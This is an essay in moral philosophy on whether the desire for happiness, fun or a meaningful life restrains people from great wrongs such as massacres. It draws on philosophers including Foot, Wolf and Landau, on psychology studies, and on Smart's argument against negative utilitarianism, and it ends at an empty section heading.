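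*True Happiness*, by Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, attributes to Foot the view that a Nazi commandant who thoroughly enjoyed his work in a death camp would not be happy, whatever he felt.

The Letter-Writers are a real example of the kind of anchor the woman has in mind. They wanted to be happy, and their idea of happiness ruled out collaboration even when refusing meant death. But they already cared a great deal about justice, which seems to be why a life saved by collaborating didn't look like happiness to them. The commandant presumably wanted to be happy too. If Foot is right about him, he was wrong to think he had succeeded, but he couldn't have discovered this from how he felt. His wish for happiness didn't keep him away from the camp.

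### Virtue as the best bet

In passages that Arpaly quotes from *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse makes the more modest claim that no other way of living gives a person a better chance of flourishing than virtue does. She compares virtue to a doctor's advice to stop smoking, exercise and drink less. Someone who follows the advice may still get lung cancer, and Hursthouse mentions a Frenchwoman who was alive at 120 after giving up smoking at 115, but neither case shows that the doctor was wrong. Similarly, she accepts that virtuous people may die young because of their virtue and that some Nazis escaped to Argentina, but doesn't think this refutes her claim. She wants flourishing to include what she calls "the smile factor", the usual signs that someone is happy with their life.

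Arpaly accepts that happy villains may be as rare as smokers who live to 100. Her objection concerns morally mediocre people, a group she thinks includes most of us. A mediocre person isn't always truthful and buys just one box of fundraising cookies, but she wouldn't conspire to send a business rival to prison. Arpaly doubts that such a person would be happier if she became more virtuous. That person may already have what happiness mostly depends on: some concern for her own well-being, people she loves, and pursuits she values for their own sake.

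Arpaly says only that a mediocre person's character doesn't lead her to do anything truly evil on *ordinary* occasions, and people seldom get the chance to commit a catastrophic act on those. If mediocrity is a good enough route to happiness, the wish to be happy gives people little reason to develop the courage they might need in a war or under a dictatorship.

Hursthouse's comparison also concerns a whole way of living, whereas the woman may have to make a single choice. Doctors are right to recommend exercise in general, but not to a man with a broken leg. A soldier who will be shot unless he fires on a crowd can agree that honest, kind people usually have happier lives and still see that refusing would end his. Hursthouse could say that a virtuous soldier would refuse anyway. That seems right, but he would refuse because he was virtuous, even though firing would give him a better chance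 of happiness.

### Wrongdoing and self-respect

Bloomfield (2016), in *Morality is necessary for happiness*, tries to prove a stronger conclusion from premises that an immoral person would accept. His reasoning has five steps:

1. A person has to be moral in order to treat like cases alike.
2. She has to treat like cases alike in order to judge herself fairly.
3. She has to judge herself fairly in order to know herself.
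4. She has to know herself in order to respect herself.
5. She has to respect herself in order to be happy.

Bloomfield explains the fourth step with the cyclist Lance Armstrong. People who admired Armstrong before they found out he had cheated were admiring someone who didn't exist. Similarly, a man who respects himself for being the greatest philosopher since Socrates, when he isn't, respects a figment of his imagination. Bloomfield supports the fifth step by pointing out that both sides accept it, since famous defenders of immorality tend to think very highly of themselves and look down on everyone else as dupes.

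The first step is the hardest to accept, because many wrongdoers seem to have good judgment. Bloomfield replies that their judgment fails when they compare themselves with others, because they unduly favor themselves, or their family, religion or country, and overlook what they have in common with the people they harm.

But a thief might judge fairly that he has no right to the money and take it anyway. Bloomfield answers that this thief lacks self-respect for a different reason, because he treats his own judgment as if it didn't count. Bloomfield also considers an egoist who thinks that everyone should use everyone else. If someone tricks this egoist and he resents it, he is objecting to being treated the way he treats others. If he doesn't resent it, he accepts being used as a tool and so lacks self-respect.

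The argument works best against cheats, who often have to deceive themselves or ignore what they know. It is less convincing about a man who kills for a cause. He may be terribly wrong about his victims and still know a good deal about himself, including his abilities, his fears and what he is prepared to do. He may also act on his own judgment at great personal sacrifice. Bloomfield can insist that such a man misunderstands himself because he doesn't see that he is fundamentally the same as his victims. But Bloomfield would need a further argument to show that this mistake lowers the man's self-respect enough to make him unhappy. Bloomfield says that these things come in degrees, although he thinks a single truly evil deed may be enough to show that something is wrong. He excludes psychopaths from the argument.

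Neera Badhwar argues in *Well-Being* (2014) that the highest well-being is happiness in an objectively worthwhile life, and that it requires virtue, which she connects with facing reality and thinking for oneself. She doesn't expect anyone to be virtuous in every part of their life. This makes her view more realistic, but it is then harder to rule out that someone who is honest and clear-sighted at home but does terrible things at work could have this well-being.

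### Fred and the flourishing wrongdoer

Foot once wrote that great happiness has to come from something deep in human nature, such as affection for children and friends, the desire to work, or love of freedom and truth. Cahn (2004), in *The Happy Immoralist*, replies with Fred, a fictional man based on several people Cahn had known. Fred wants fame, wealth and a reputation for honesty. He is treacherous and cares nothing for friends or truth, but through cunning and luck he has achieved all three aims. He now enjoys his luxuries and the praise for his integrity, and he has no worries. Cahn says that Fred is plainly happy, and that philosophers who deny it really mean that they are not happy with him. The article's abstract compares Fred to Glaucon's unjust man.

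Jeffrie Murphy objects in *The Unhappy Immoralist* that Cahn has assumed what he needed to prove. Plato offered a deeper idea of happiness, which Murphy describes as the satisfaction of having a personality in which everything a full human life requires fits together. Plato never denied that a wicked man could be happy in the ordinary sense. Fred can have plenty of pleasure, but he lacks the integrity and capacity for real friendship that the deeper happiness requires. Murphy admits that this changes the ordinary meaning of "happiness", but thinks such changes can teach people something. Socrates similarly changed the meaning of "harm" when he said that nobody can harm a good man, so physically injuring a good man would not refute him.

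Murphy also argues that Fred may be less contented than he looks. Fred depends on other people's admiration, which he can't fully control, so he must feel or repress some fear of losing it. Murphy borrows from the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who thought people who live for worldly things must keep finding new desires as old ones grow stale, and end in boredom and despair. This may be true of many people like Fred. But parents fear for their children, and friendships end, so a life built on love also depends on things nobody controls.

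Murphy's last argument is that he pities Fred, which would make no sense if Fred were truly happy. But Arpaly, following the philosopher Brad Hooker, remarks that people say "oh, the poor thing!" when they hear that a stranger has cancer, and don't say it when they hear that he has been cheating and stealing. According to a summary by Oxford University Press, Cahn answered Murphy with two more fictional but realistic cases in which immoral acts seem to make people happier. In their later book *Happiness and Goodness* (2015), Cahn and Vitrano say that living well takes both morality and happiness, but that a person can have either without the other.

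Fred is a fairly small-scale villain, and in one respect he is an easy case for Foot, because he has none of the attachments on her list. The commandant is a harder case because he could love his children, enjoy his friends' company, take pride in his work and believe that he was fighting for his country's freedom. His attachment to truth would fall short, but that alone probably wouldn't spoil his happiness.

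Bernard Williams wrote in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that some horrible people are not at all miserable. If we judged them as we judge an animal, by "the bright eye" and "gleaming coat", they would be "dangerously flourishing" (quoted in Bloomfield). Williams accepted that such people may be rare, but he thought even one would be a problem for anyone who wants to base morality on psychological health, because it would show that a wicked person can be psychologically healthy.

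### Which happiness a person wants

For the woman, the dispute over Fred depends on how happiness is defined. If happiness includes virtue by definition, an atrocity can't make anyone happy, but she may want only the ordinary kind of happiness that Fred has. If happiness doesn't require virtue, whether people who do terrible things are happy is a question of fact, and the answer may vary from person to person.

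Aristotle's followers might say that this leaves out their actual view. Kneer and Haybron (2023) point out in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* that philosophers have usually treated the link between virtue and happiness as a discovery about what is good for people, not a definition. If these philosophers are right, and the woman wants whatever is truly good for her, an atrocity would defeat her purpose even if she felt wonderful afterwards.

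But a woman who wants a truly good life could still commit a great wrong if she thinks that a good life requires it, just as the brother withholds the penicillin because he thinks it would kill his sister. Plato's tyrant and Foot's commandant are both in this position. Plato, Foot and Bloomfield all need to say that people can be badly wrong about whether they are happy, since otherwise Fred's contentment would show that he is happy. But the more easily people make that mistake, the less their wish for happiness will keep them from great wrongdoing.

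The woman would be less dangerous if she wanted virtue itself. If she wants to be just and kind, and understands what that involves, she won't kill millions as long as she keeps that aim and lives up to it. But then her wish to be happy does little to restrain her. Many people who describe happiness as a safeguard are probably relying on their own decency without mentioning it.

### Whether people call a contented wrongdoer happy

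Phillips and colleagues tested what people ordinarily mean by "happy". In their first study, participants read about a nurse, a janitor or an uncle who nearly always felt good, rarely felt bad and was highly satisfied with life. In one version the nurse, Sarah, felt this way because she gave sick children vitamins that tasted like gummy bears. In the other she was poisoning the children with pesticide, and as she fell asleep she liked to think about how many had died. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character was happy. The researchers left out anyone who didn't accept that the character felt good and was satisfied.

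The table gives average ratings from this study and two later ones.

| Statement, and who rated it | Morally good life | Morally bad life |
|---|---|---|
| "Is happy": 269 people who read one version | 6.34 | 5.44 |
| "Is happy": 184 people who read both versions | 6.48 | 5.63 |
| "Is happy": 117 people who had first watched a lecture on happiness | 6.27 | 3.88 |
| "Is happy": part of a group of 203 | 6.59 | 5.87 |
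| "Feels good": the rest of that group | 6.60 | 6.57 |

People gave the immoral characters lower ratings even when they could see that morality was the only difference between the two stories. Happiness researchers did so as much as everyone else. The lectures in the third row tested whether people gave bad characters lower ratings because they didn't want them to have something good. Half the participants heard about research linking happiness with selfishness and poor health, which lowered their opinion of happiness but didn't significantly change the effect of morality on their ratings. The last two rows suggest that people thought the immoral characters felt just as good as the moral ones but were somewhat less happy. Phillips and colleagues conclude that morality is part of the ordinary concept of happiness.

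Kneer and Haybron draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They point out that people in the first study rated the immoral characters' happiness well above the midpoint of 4, so on average they agreed that a woman who enjoyed poisoning children was happy. Plato and Aristotle thought that wickedness ruins happiness, and a drop of about one point on a seven-point scale doesn't support them. Kneer and Haybron suspect that participants assumed anyone so depraved must have some inner turmoil, however the story described them. The original data give this some support. When people who had read both versions explained their ratings, about 48 per cent said that the characters felt differently, and only about 22 per cent said that morality mattered in itself.

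The 3.88 rating is an exception because it falls just below the midpoint. This may be partly because the researchers didn't screen that group for people who refused to believe that the character felt good. The "feels good" ratings, however, pose some difficulty for Kneer and Haybron's view, although someone can feel good and still have something wrong with them.

In another of the experiments, 201 people read about either a shallow liar who used others to get ahead or a white supremacist who devoted his life to violent terrorism. They rated the terrorist happier (5.74) than the liar (5.23). Phillips and colleagues suggest that the terrorist's life may have seemed to have a deeper meaning. Whether a wicked life can have such meaning is a separate question. So the woman can't rely on the ordinary meaning of "happy" to exclude even a terrorist.

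### Whether good people are happier

How people use the word "happy" doesn't show how wrongdoers feel. Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025), in *Are moral people happier?*, compared people's reports of their own well-being with how people who knew them rated their compassion, honesty, fairness and similar qualities. The participants were two groups of American students (221 and 286), 711 Chinese employees, and 281 Americans whose acquaintances had named them as among the most moral, least moral or most average people they knew. Those rated as more moral generally reported being happier and finding more meaning in life. Differences in religiosity and in how much the raters liked them didn't explain this away.

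Sun reports in Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?* that the link with happiness appeared in only one of the two student groups, although the link with meaning was more consistent. She also says the studies can't show whether being good makes people happy, since unhappy people may be too taken up with their own troubles to care much about others.

Other research also links moral character to well-being. *Prospective associations between strengths of moral character and health* followed 1,209 American employees and found that those who lived by high moral standards had 21 to 51 per cent lower odds of depression. PsyPost's *Aristotle was right* describes another set of studies, in which people tended to feel better than usual when they were more compassionate, patient and self-controlled than usual.

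This is decent evidence that everyday kindness and honesty don't make people miserable, but much weaker evidence about Fred. Sun and colleagues sensibly relied on reputation because they didn't trust people to judge their own morality. Because Fred has an excellent reputation, he would appear in their data as a good man who was happy.

### Psychopathic traits and well-being

People with psychopathic traits are a better test, because they tend to lack empathy and remorse. If happiness depended on caring about others, they should be clearly less happy. In an earlier study, Love and Holder found that students with these traits were less happy, and attributed this to poor relationships. Joshanloo also found lower well-being among the more psychopathic of 1,177 Korean adults (*Conceptions of Happiness Mediate the Relationship Between the Dark Triad and Well-Being*, 2021). But Limone, Sinatra and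 Monacis found no significant link between psychopathy and well-being among 460 people (*Orientations to Happiness between the Dark Triad Traits and Subjective Well-Being*, 2020).

One reason for the disagreement may be that psychopathy combines traits with opposite effects. Durand (2016), in *Demystification of the Relationship Between Psychopathy and Happiness*, gave questionnaires to 572 adults from the general population. Men who were more fearless, socially dominant and resistant to stress reported more lasting happiness (correlations between 0.27 and 0.36), while men who were more impulsive, manipulative and inclined to blame others reported less (correlations between −0.28 and −0.32). A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The total psychopathy score had no relationship with the men's happiness and a weak negative one with the women's. Blasco-Belled, Tejada-Gallardo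 and colleagues (2023), in *The links of subjective and psychological well-being with the Dark Triad traits*, likewise found across 55 studies with 26,252 participants that boldness went with higher well-being, while antagonism and lack of restraint went with lower.

So callousness itself doesn't make people happier. The traits that go with happiness are calmness and confidence, which good people can have too. But *The relationship between psychopathic personality, well-being, and* reports that people high in psychopathic traits may be no less happy than others if they are also calm and confident enough. Such a person sounds rather like Williams's man with the bright eye.

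### What averages leave out

Suppose a harmful trait has a correlation of this size, −0.3, with happiness, and both follow a bell curve. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the trait, higher than about 98 per cent of people, would on average be 0.6 standard deviations less happy than a typical person. But around 26 per cent of people with that score would still be happier than average. The woman claims that happiness would keep people from ever committing a catastrophic act, so these exceptions matter more to her claim than the average does.

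The studies are also far too small to be likely to include anyone who could order a massacre and sleep soundly afterwards. Sun and colleagues had 1,499 participants. If one adult in 100,000 were such a person, a random sample of that size would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of including at least one. The least moral people in the study were only the least moral people whom somebody knew and was willing to name, and who agreed to fill in a questionnaire.

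A more basic difficulty is that these studies measure character in everyday life. A man may be kind to his family, honest with his colleagues and happy, and then help to kill people because he has come to believe they are a threat. Before the killing, he would have counted as evidence that good people are happier. Even if everyone who took part in genocide was wretched afterwards, the wish to be happy could have stopped only those who expected to feel that way.

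## Whether fun and meaning can come from doing harm

The woman could reply that she never meant to rely on happiness alone. She also wants fun and a meaningful life, and she may think killing people couldn't give her either, even if a villain like Fred can be content. Her critic thinks people can enjoy almost anything and find meaning in almost any cause. He has the stronger case about fun. Philosophers disagree about meaning, partly because some are asking how a life feels to the person living it and others what that life is worth.

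### Whether cruelty can be fun

If Oh and Pham are right that fun consists of enjoyable engagement and a sense of liberation, then fun can come from doing harm, because the rules people feel free of may include the rule against hurting others. In *Desire and Meaning in Life*, Arpaly counts the thrill of casting aside social conventions among the pleasures that people can have and mice can't, and thinks the Marquis de Sade probably found his adventures worth reminiscing about.

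A person can also enjoy harmful work without being cruel. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for complete absorption in a task that is difficult but within a person's abilities, and he admitted that flow can serve destructive ends. Flow depends on how well the task fits the person's skills, regardless of its purpose. An official who had to find track and engines for trains to a death camp could become as absorbed as someone solving a chess problem, and on most days he might not think about the passengers.

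Other people are attracted to the violence itself. Psychologists who study former combatants and people who took part in the Rwandan genocide call this "appetitive aggression", violence that someone finds exciting or satisfying rather than a reaction to a threat. Research on former fighters has to rely heavily on what they say about their past, and a man may exaggerate his enjoyment to sound fearless or hide it out of shame. The woman's claim is about what she would do before she had ever killed, and even an honest answer from a former fighter may not reveal whether he expected to enjoy killing at that point.

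The best argument that doing harm can't be fun probably comes from Deutsch, who holds that fun requires all of a person's ideas, including the unconscious ones, to be in harmony. A man who has to get drunk before he can shoot prisoners is overriding some objection of his own, so he isn't having fun in Deutsch's sense, even if he laughs while he does it. This would rule out fun in a good deal of real cruelty, but only where the killer has an objection to override. Deutsch could say that a man with no objection must be shielding his ideas about the victims from criticism. That may often be true, but a man can also hold a terrible idea because nobody he knows has ever criticised it.

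Fun also can't anchor a person's other values, because it depends on them. Arpaly describes a baseball fan, Marcia, who suffers through decades of defeats before the Boston Red Sox win the World Series. Marcia doesn't support the team for the pleasure. Its victories please her only because she already wants it to win, and people who don't want that get no pleasure from them. In the same way, the woman would get no fun from a massacre because she wants people to live. If she came to hate some group, she would probably start to enjoy hearing about their defeats.

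Arpaly adds that people easily develop a second motive in addition to their first. A fan who wants her team to win may also come to want the pleasure she feels when it does. A man who began killing for a cause might likewise keep killing partly for the excitement.

### The case that any cause can give a life meaning

Meaning seems more likely than fun to keep people from catastrophic acts, since people will put up with a great deal of misery for it. Arpaly builds a theory of meaning on this willingness. Her examples include Joseba, who trains for ultra-marathons and is often in severe pain, and Phirose, who found raising children mostly drudgery and would do it again. She suggests that something gives meaning to a person's life if he wants it for its own sake, and strongly enough to accept a significantly worse balance of pleasure over displeasure to have it. It also has to be present in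 his life, and he has to know that it is. She leaves out wants that people share with mice, such as the want for air or water.

Arpaly's theory doesn't require that what a person wants be good. Her examples of things people want for their own sake include the victory of a sports team, the world's biggest ball of twine and the demise of their enemies. A man who would endure cold, hunger and danger to see a neighbouring people destroyed seems to meet her conditions as well as Joseba does. She sympathises with Frankfurt's claim that Hitler's life could have been meaningful but doesn't try to settle the question.

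Other philosophers have accepted this conclusion outright. *Immorality and the Meaning of Life* (Landau, 2011) discusses several of them and argues against their views. Paul Edwards thought a meaningful life needs zest and some overall goal or deep attachment. He accepted that a man could truthfully say his life had meaning while he was a convinced Nazi, even though most of what he did was extremely harmful. John Kekes thinks a meaningful life requires a person to identify genuinely with what he does and succeed at it. He points to the many dedicated Nazi and Communist mass murderers who did both and took great satisfaction in their work.

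Landau adapts an example from Kekes about a man called Frank, who is a drunkard until he joins the SS. His life then becomes focused and coherent. He has an ideal, the Third Reich, and a purpose, annihilating its enemies. He feels contented, respects himself, belongs to something greater than himself, and has a considerable effect on other people's lives by murdering them. Someone who agrees with Kekes can wish that Frank had kept drinking and still say that his life became meaningful, because on this view a murderer can have a meaningful life just as he can have good taste in music.

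A common objection is that if meaning depends only on the person's attitude, it is too easy to get. On that view, a man who believed his life was meaningful because he had exactly 3,732 hairs on his head would be right. Arpaly has a good answer, which uses John Rawls's example of a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. She agrees that such a life would be meaningless for any ordinary adult, but says this is because ordinary adults also want company, some mental challenge and relief from monotony, and a life of counting grass would frustrate those wants.

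Her answer doesn't exclude Frank. Organised killing can provide comrades, difficult problems and plenty of variety. It does frustrate another want, that other people not suffer, but only in those who have that want and extend it to the victims. Arpaly's view that people often don't know what they want gives the woman a little encouragement. In Arpaly's example, Claire's economics classes have convinced her that everyone, including herself, is selfish. One day she swerves into a tree to avoid a child who has run in front of her car, which shows that she cared about other people all along. Some would-be killers may similarly discover that they care about their victims, though they may not discover it until they are about to kill.

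### Loving what is worth loving

The philosopher Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007) gives the best-known account of why Frank's life was not meaningful. She thinks philosophers miss many of people's most important motives by sorting all motives into self-interest and duty. When she stays up all night sewing wings for her daughter's butterfly costume, she does it out of love, not for her own good or because morality requires it. People can love philosophy, music or a garden in much the same way.

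Wolf thinks a person's life has meaning when they love something worthy of love and engage with it in a positive way. Admiring it from a distance is not enough. She also distinguishes the fulfilment that comes from doing what one loves from ordinary fun. A roller coaster or a hot fudge sundae can give intense pleasure without fulfilment, and writing a book or nursing a sick friend can be fulfilling even when it is thoroughly unpleasant.

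Wolf uses the Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, to show that fulfilment is not enough. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity and inject Sisyphus with something that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would give his life meaning. Wolf replies that his work is as futile as before. She even suspects he is in one way worse off, because either he sees something in the stone that isn't there or he has lost the intelligence to notice how dull his task is. The woman's critic has a similar case in mind. If her captors made her love killing, Taylor would have to say they had given her life a new meaning, but Wolf could say they had damaged her.

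Usefulness alone isn't enough to make a life meaningful either. Suppose Sisyphus's stone happens to frighten away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town. If he doesn't know or care about this, Wolf thinks it adds no meaning to his life.

On Wolf's theory, someone devoted to murder as such gets no meaning from it, because nobody can get meaning from a project of wholly negative value, and a child molester gets none from molesting children, whatever he may think or feel. Wolf gives the example of a cult member who sincerely but mistakenly thinks it worthwhile to obey her leader and make him more powerful, and Frank would be mistaken in the same way.

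But Frank might say that he loved his country, his comrades or his children, not murder, and at least some of these are worth loving. Wolf's example of a mother who lives for her daughter provides part of an answer. The mother could reasonably agonise over whether to break the law to save her daughter's life. But if she breaks it to get her daughter into an elite private school, the two may become closer while their relationship becomes a poorer source of meaning, because its value depends partly on its not being cut off from morality. By this reasoning, Frank's friendships could have given his life some meaning, but killing people alongside his friends would not have added to that meaning and might well have spoiled it.

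The theory needs a way to tell what is worth loving, and Wolf admits that she has no account of this that satisfies her. She does not think a community can settle it by agreeing, since five thousand people can be wrong about value if one person can, and whole societies have been. That is a good reason not to be impressed when a nation celebrates a massacre. But she also expects almost anything that many people have valued for a long time to be valuable, and people have valued conquest and military glory for thousands of years. She allows that there may be exceptions, and these would presumably be among them, but a young man brought up to admire conquerors could not learn that from her theory.

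Wolf, following Bernard Williams, also accepts that meaning and morality can conflict. What gives a person's life meaning may be what gives him any interest in the world. If he could behave morally only by giving it up, he might stop caring about anything, including his reasons for being moral. Wolf thinks there is no guarantee that morality should take priority. She says that people who face such a conflict deserve sympathy, and that others may sometimes be grateful when they decide against morality.

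Wolf isn't defending massacres. But suppose a man lives for his people and believes that only destroying a neighbouring people can save them. His people are worth loving, and his aim is not wholly bad. Wolf could reply that he is wrong about the danger, or that slaughtering the neighbours is not a positive way of engaging with anything. Both replies seem reasonable. But because she allows meaning to outweigh morality in some cases, she can't reject his plan just because it is immoral.

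### Lives that are worse than pointless

Landau argues for a stricter limit. He starts from the reasons people give when they call their own lives meaningless. For example, a scientist never reached the top of her profession, an activist has lost faith in his ideology, or parents have lost a child. In each case, they think their lives no longer have enough worth. Landau infers that a meaningful life has to reach a certain level of value overall. Morality affects that overall value, as love, knowledge and art do, so meaning can't be independent of morality the way musical taste is. Frank's crimes lower the value of his life so much that nothing else in it could make it meaningful.

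A person doesn't have to do much moral good or avoid all wrongdoing to have a meaningful life. Mozart's life was meaningful because of his music. Landau mentions the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his wife and five children without support so that he could paint. Many people think his life was meaningful anyway, though others hesitate. Landau thinks nobody would call a painter's life meaningful if he had to commit murders like Jack the Ripper's to find inspiration.

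Kekes objects that if immoral lives can't be meaningful, it is hard to explain why so many people lead them. Landau answers that these people may prefer satisfaction to meaning, be weak-willed, or wrongly believe that what they are doing is meaningful. This adequately defends his theory, but it doesn't help the woman much, because in all three cases the wish for a meaningful life has failed to keep people from living immorally.

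Thaddeus Metz reaches a similar conclusion. In his summary for *Reconsidering Meaning in Life*, a collection edited by Morioka (2015), he proposes that a life is meaningful roughly to the extent that a person uses reason in a sophisticated way and directs it towards the basic conditions of human existence, meaning those that explain many of the others. These include gravity and light, communication and labour, and community and character. Great meaning comes from engaging with them positively, by discovering, protecting or respecting them. A man who plans a genocide may reason with great skill about how a society holds together, but he uses that knowledge to destroy one. Metz's account, like Wolf's, rules out such a case mainly by requiring that the engagement be positive.

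Stevenson's *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life* reports that one of Metz's tests for any theory of meaning in life is whether it explains why degrading behaviour undercuts the meaning that good consequences would otherwise give. So even if a massacre did lead to the better society promised by the man who ordered it, he could not simply claim the benefits as the meaning of his life. It isn't obvious whether the degradation would cancel all of that meaning or only some.

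Laurence Thomas (2005), in *Morality and a Meaningful Life*, takes a position in between. He finds it too strong to say that an evil person can't have a meaningful life, but he would like to think that a decent person has a better chance of one. If Hitler's life was meaningful, Thomas wants that to have been a fluke. Hursthouse takes a similar view of virtue and happiness. Both views allow for rare exceptions, and those people can still kill millions.

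Landau's threshold puts Frank in the same class as the man who counts blades of grass, which seems unfair to the grass counter, who has wasted his time but done no harm. In *Anti-Meaning and Why It Matters*, Campbell and Nyholm (2015) suggest that lives and activities can be "anti-meaningful" as well as meaningless. In Hauskeller's (2016) summary of their paper, anti-meaning is the polar opposite of meaning, and a life that has it is worse than an empty one. In *Meaning, Anti-Meaning, and the Knowledge of Death*, Nyholm gives the example of people who come to believe a crazy conspiracy theory and storm the capital of a democracy, leaving several people dead.

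If meaning were measured on a scale where the grass counter scored 0, Frank might have scored 2 as a drunkard and −1,000 after a few years in the SS. He would have thought the whole time that his life was gaining meaning. The conspiracy believers presumably felt the same as they marched on the capital. Anti-meaning therefore describes what is wrong with such lives better than meaninglessness does, but it doesn't make the mistake any easier to notice for the people living them.

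Stevenson proposes that a life gains meaning by making other people or animals better off and loses it by making them worse off, and that the balance determines how meaningful the life is. Intentions and virtue don't count in themselves. He imagines a secret diary in which Nelson Mandela confesses that he only ever wanted to become a despot. Stevenson thinks Mandela's life would have been just as meaningful if he had done the same good.

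This theory condemns Stalin, but it has an awkward consequence in less one-sided cases. Suppose a surgeon saves 300 people and secretly murders five. If each life counts equally and nobody else is affected, the balance is 295 lives in his favour, and the theory makes his life very meaningful. Landau would probably disagree, because he thinks good and bad can offset each other only up to a point. The woman should hope Landau is right. If only the balance matters, a wish for meaning could lead her to kill whenever she believed she would save more people by doing so.

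Stevenson's argument against Kekes starts from the premise that people usually admire meaningful lives and see making their own lives more meaningful as a reason to do something. If a mass murderer's life were meaningful, others would have a reason to admire him and even to imitate him, which Stevenson finds absurd. Kekes could answer that the reason exists but is overwhelmingly outweighed, just as a thief's profit is a reason to steal, though not a good enough one. That answer is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a wish for meaning, by itself, points people away from atrocity.

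### Wanting to feel that one matters

Even if Wolf and Landau are right about Frank, he still felt a sense of meaning, and that feeling moved him to join the SS. Landau (2022), in *Can there be overly meaningful lives?*, accepts that a young SS recruit may feel his life is more meaningful than ever while he fights for a hideous cause and commits terrible crimes.

Landau adds that the recruit's autonomy and critical thinking decline while his sense of meaning grows. A follower who works to expand a dishonest guru's collection of Rolls-Royces suffers the same loss. Felt meaning is therefore risky to rely on, because a person may gain it by giving up the abilities that would have let him see the cause was worthless. Landau concludes that people should sometimes avoid adding to the meaning in their lives, or even try to reduce it, when it conflicts with other things they value.

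Hardship may not deter such a recruit. Landau cites research by Baumeister and colleagues (2013), who found that people with more stress, worry and anxiety tended to be less happy but to find more meaning in their lives. The research also linked a sense of meaning with being a giver and happiness with being a taker. These correlations come from everyday life and can't show how anyone feels about killing, but they do suggest that misery need not make a task feel pointless. The link with giving offers the woman some comfort if she is thinking of purely selfish cruelty. But a man who believes he is killing to protect his people, and sacrificing a lot to do so, probably thinks of himself as a giver.

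The psychologist Arie Kruglanski has a theory of how people come to look for significance in violence, which he calls significance quest theory. It has three parts, and Frank's story can illustrate them:

1. Something makes a person feel that he doesn't count, or that he could count for more. Frank may have lost his job, or watched his neighbours cross the street to avoid him.
2. He comes across a narrative that tells him how to matter, and in which violence is the way. The party tells Frank that his country's enemies are to blame and that brave men will destroy them.
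3. He joins a group that believes the narrative and rewards him for acting on it. Frank's new comrades respect him for what his old neighbours would have called murder.

The theory needs the narrative and the group as well as the loss of significance, because most people who are humiliated never kill anyone. Interviews with violent extremists alone can't confirm it, since nearly everybody can remember being humiliated. Researchers would have to study people who suffered similar setbacks and stayed peaceful, too, and find out whether they lacked the narrative or the group. A researcher might also fit the theory to each case afterwards, because almost any unhappy event can count as a loss of significance.

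If the theory is roughly right, the wish to matter can draw someone towards killing as well as hold him back. Stevenson's distinction between meaning and significance helps explain why. Significance is the amount of effect a life has on others, good or bad. He imagines a man called Trent who could burn down a library containing all the world's knowledge. Doing so would make Trent's life more significant but not more meaningful. Herostratus is still remembered because he is said to have burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus in antiquity to make himself famous.

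The woman may object that she wants her life to be meaningful in Wolf's sense, and doesn't want to be another Herostratus. If she is right about herself, and also judges correctly what is worth loving, her aim gives her a strong reason never to take part in a massacre. But people can't always tell which of the two they want. Arpaly describes a schoolgirl, Tonya, who is excited by the thought of invitations from the popular girls and concludes that she wants to go to their parties, when in fact she only wants to be invited. A recruit who thinks he loves the cause may similarly want little more than his comrades' respect, which he could have earned in a fire brigade instead.

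## When valuing happiness itself recommends killing

Suppose the woman doesn't care about glory or her comrades' respect, and wants everyone to be happy, not only herself. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued that this aim, or the wish to end suffering, could give someone reason to kill everybody. If they are right, even the present-aims claim is in doubt, because her aim could lead her to kill without anyone first brainwashing her or damaging her brain.

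### Smart's ruler

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that people should seek "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with the case of a ruler who has a weapon that would kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering, however small, that everyone now alive would otherwise go through before dying naturally, so a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have a duty to use it. Smart thought using it would obviously be wicked.

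Philosophers now use "negative utilitarianism" for the theory that people should only minimise suffering. Traditional utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering. An imaginary world of only three people can illustrate how the two theories differ, using invented numbers for each person's future happiness and suffering.

| Person | Future happiness | Future suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80 | 10 |
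| Ben | 60 | 20 |
| Cleo | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 80 |

If the ruler kills them, both totals fall to 0. A negative utilitarian compares 80 units of suffering with none and tells him to kill them. Happiness plays no part in this comparison, so the answer would be the same if Ada could look forward to a million units of it, or if the only suffering left in the world were one mild headache. A traditional utilitarian calculates that leaving them alone is worth 160 − 80 = 80, which is better than 0, and tells him not to kill them. Smart's result therefore depends on the premise that happiness counts for nothing, and on the less obvious premise that a painless death does no harm in itself.

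Some people hold a weaker view, on which happiness counts but suffering counts more. In this example, they would agree with the traditional utilitarian if they counted suffering less than twice as much as happiness. If they counted it three times as much, the balance would be 160 − 3 × 80 = −80, and the ruler would again have a duty to kill.

Smart found similar consequences on a smaller scale. A painless murder would benefit the victim by sparing them years of toothache and illness, and the victim's friends would have no good reason to mourn. The state could even license murders, provided they didn't cause disorder. Popper also held that people should tolerate the tolerant and that there should be no tyranny, and a ruler who blew up the world would probably violate both principles. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and destroying the world would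 prevent that misery. If Popper kept his other principles as independent rules, they would conflict with the demand to reduce suffering, and Smart thought anyone who took that demand seriously would have to put it first.

Few philosophers defend negative utilitarianism. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, says he knows of no mainstream philosopher who ever has, although the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* accuses him of misrepresenting both the theory and Popper. The woman can say she never held the theory. She wants people to be happy, and Smart thought this aim worked better in his example because the enjoyment in the lives the weapon would destroy also counts.

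### Happier replacements

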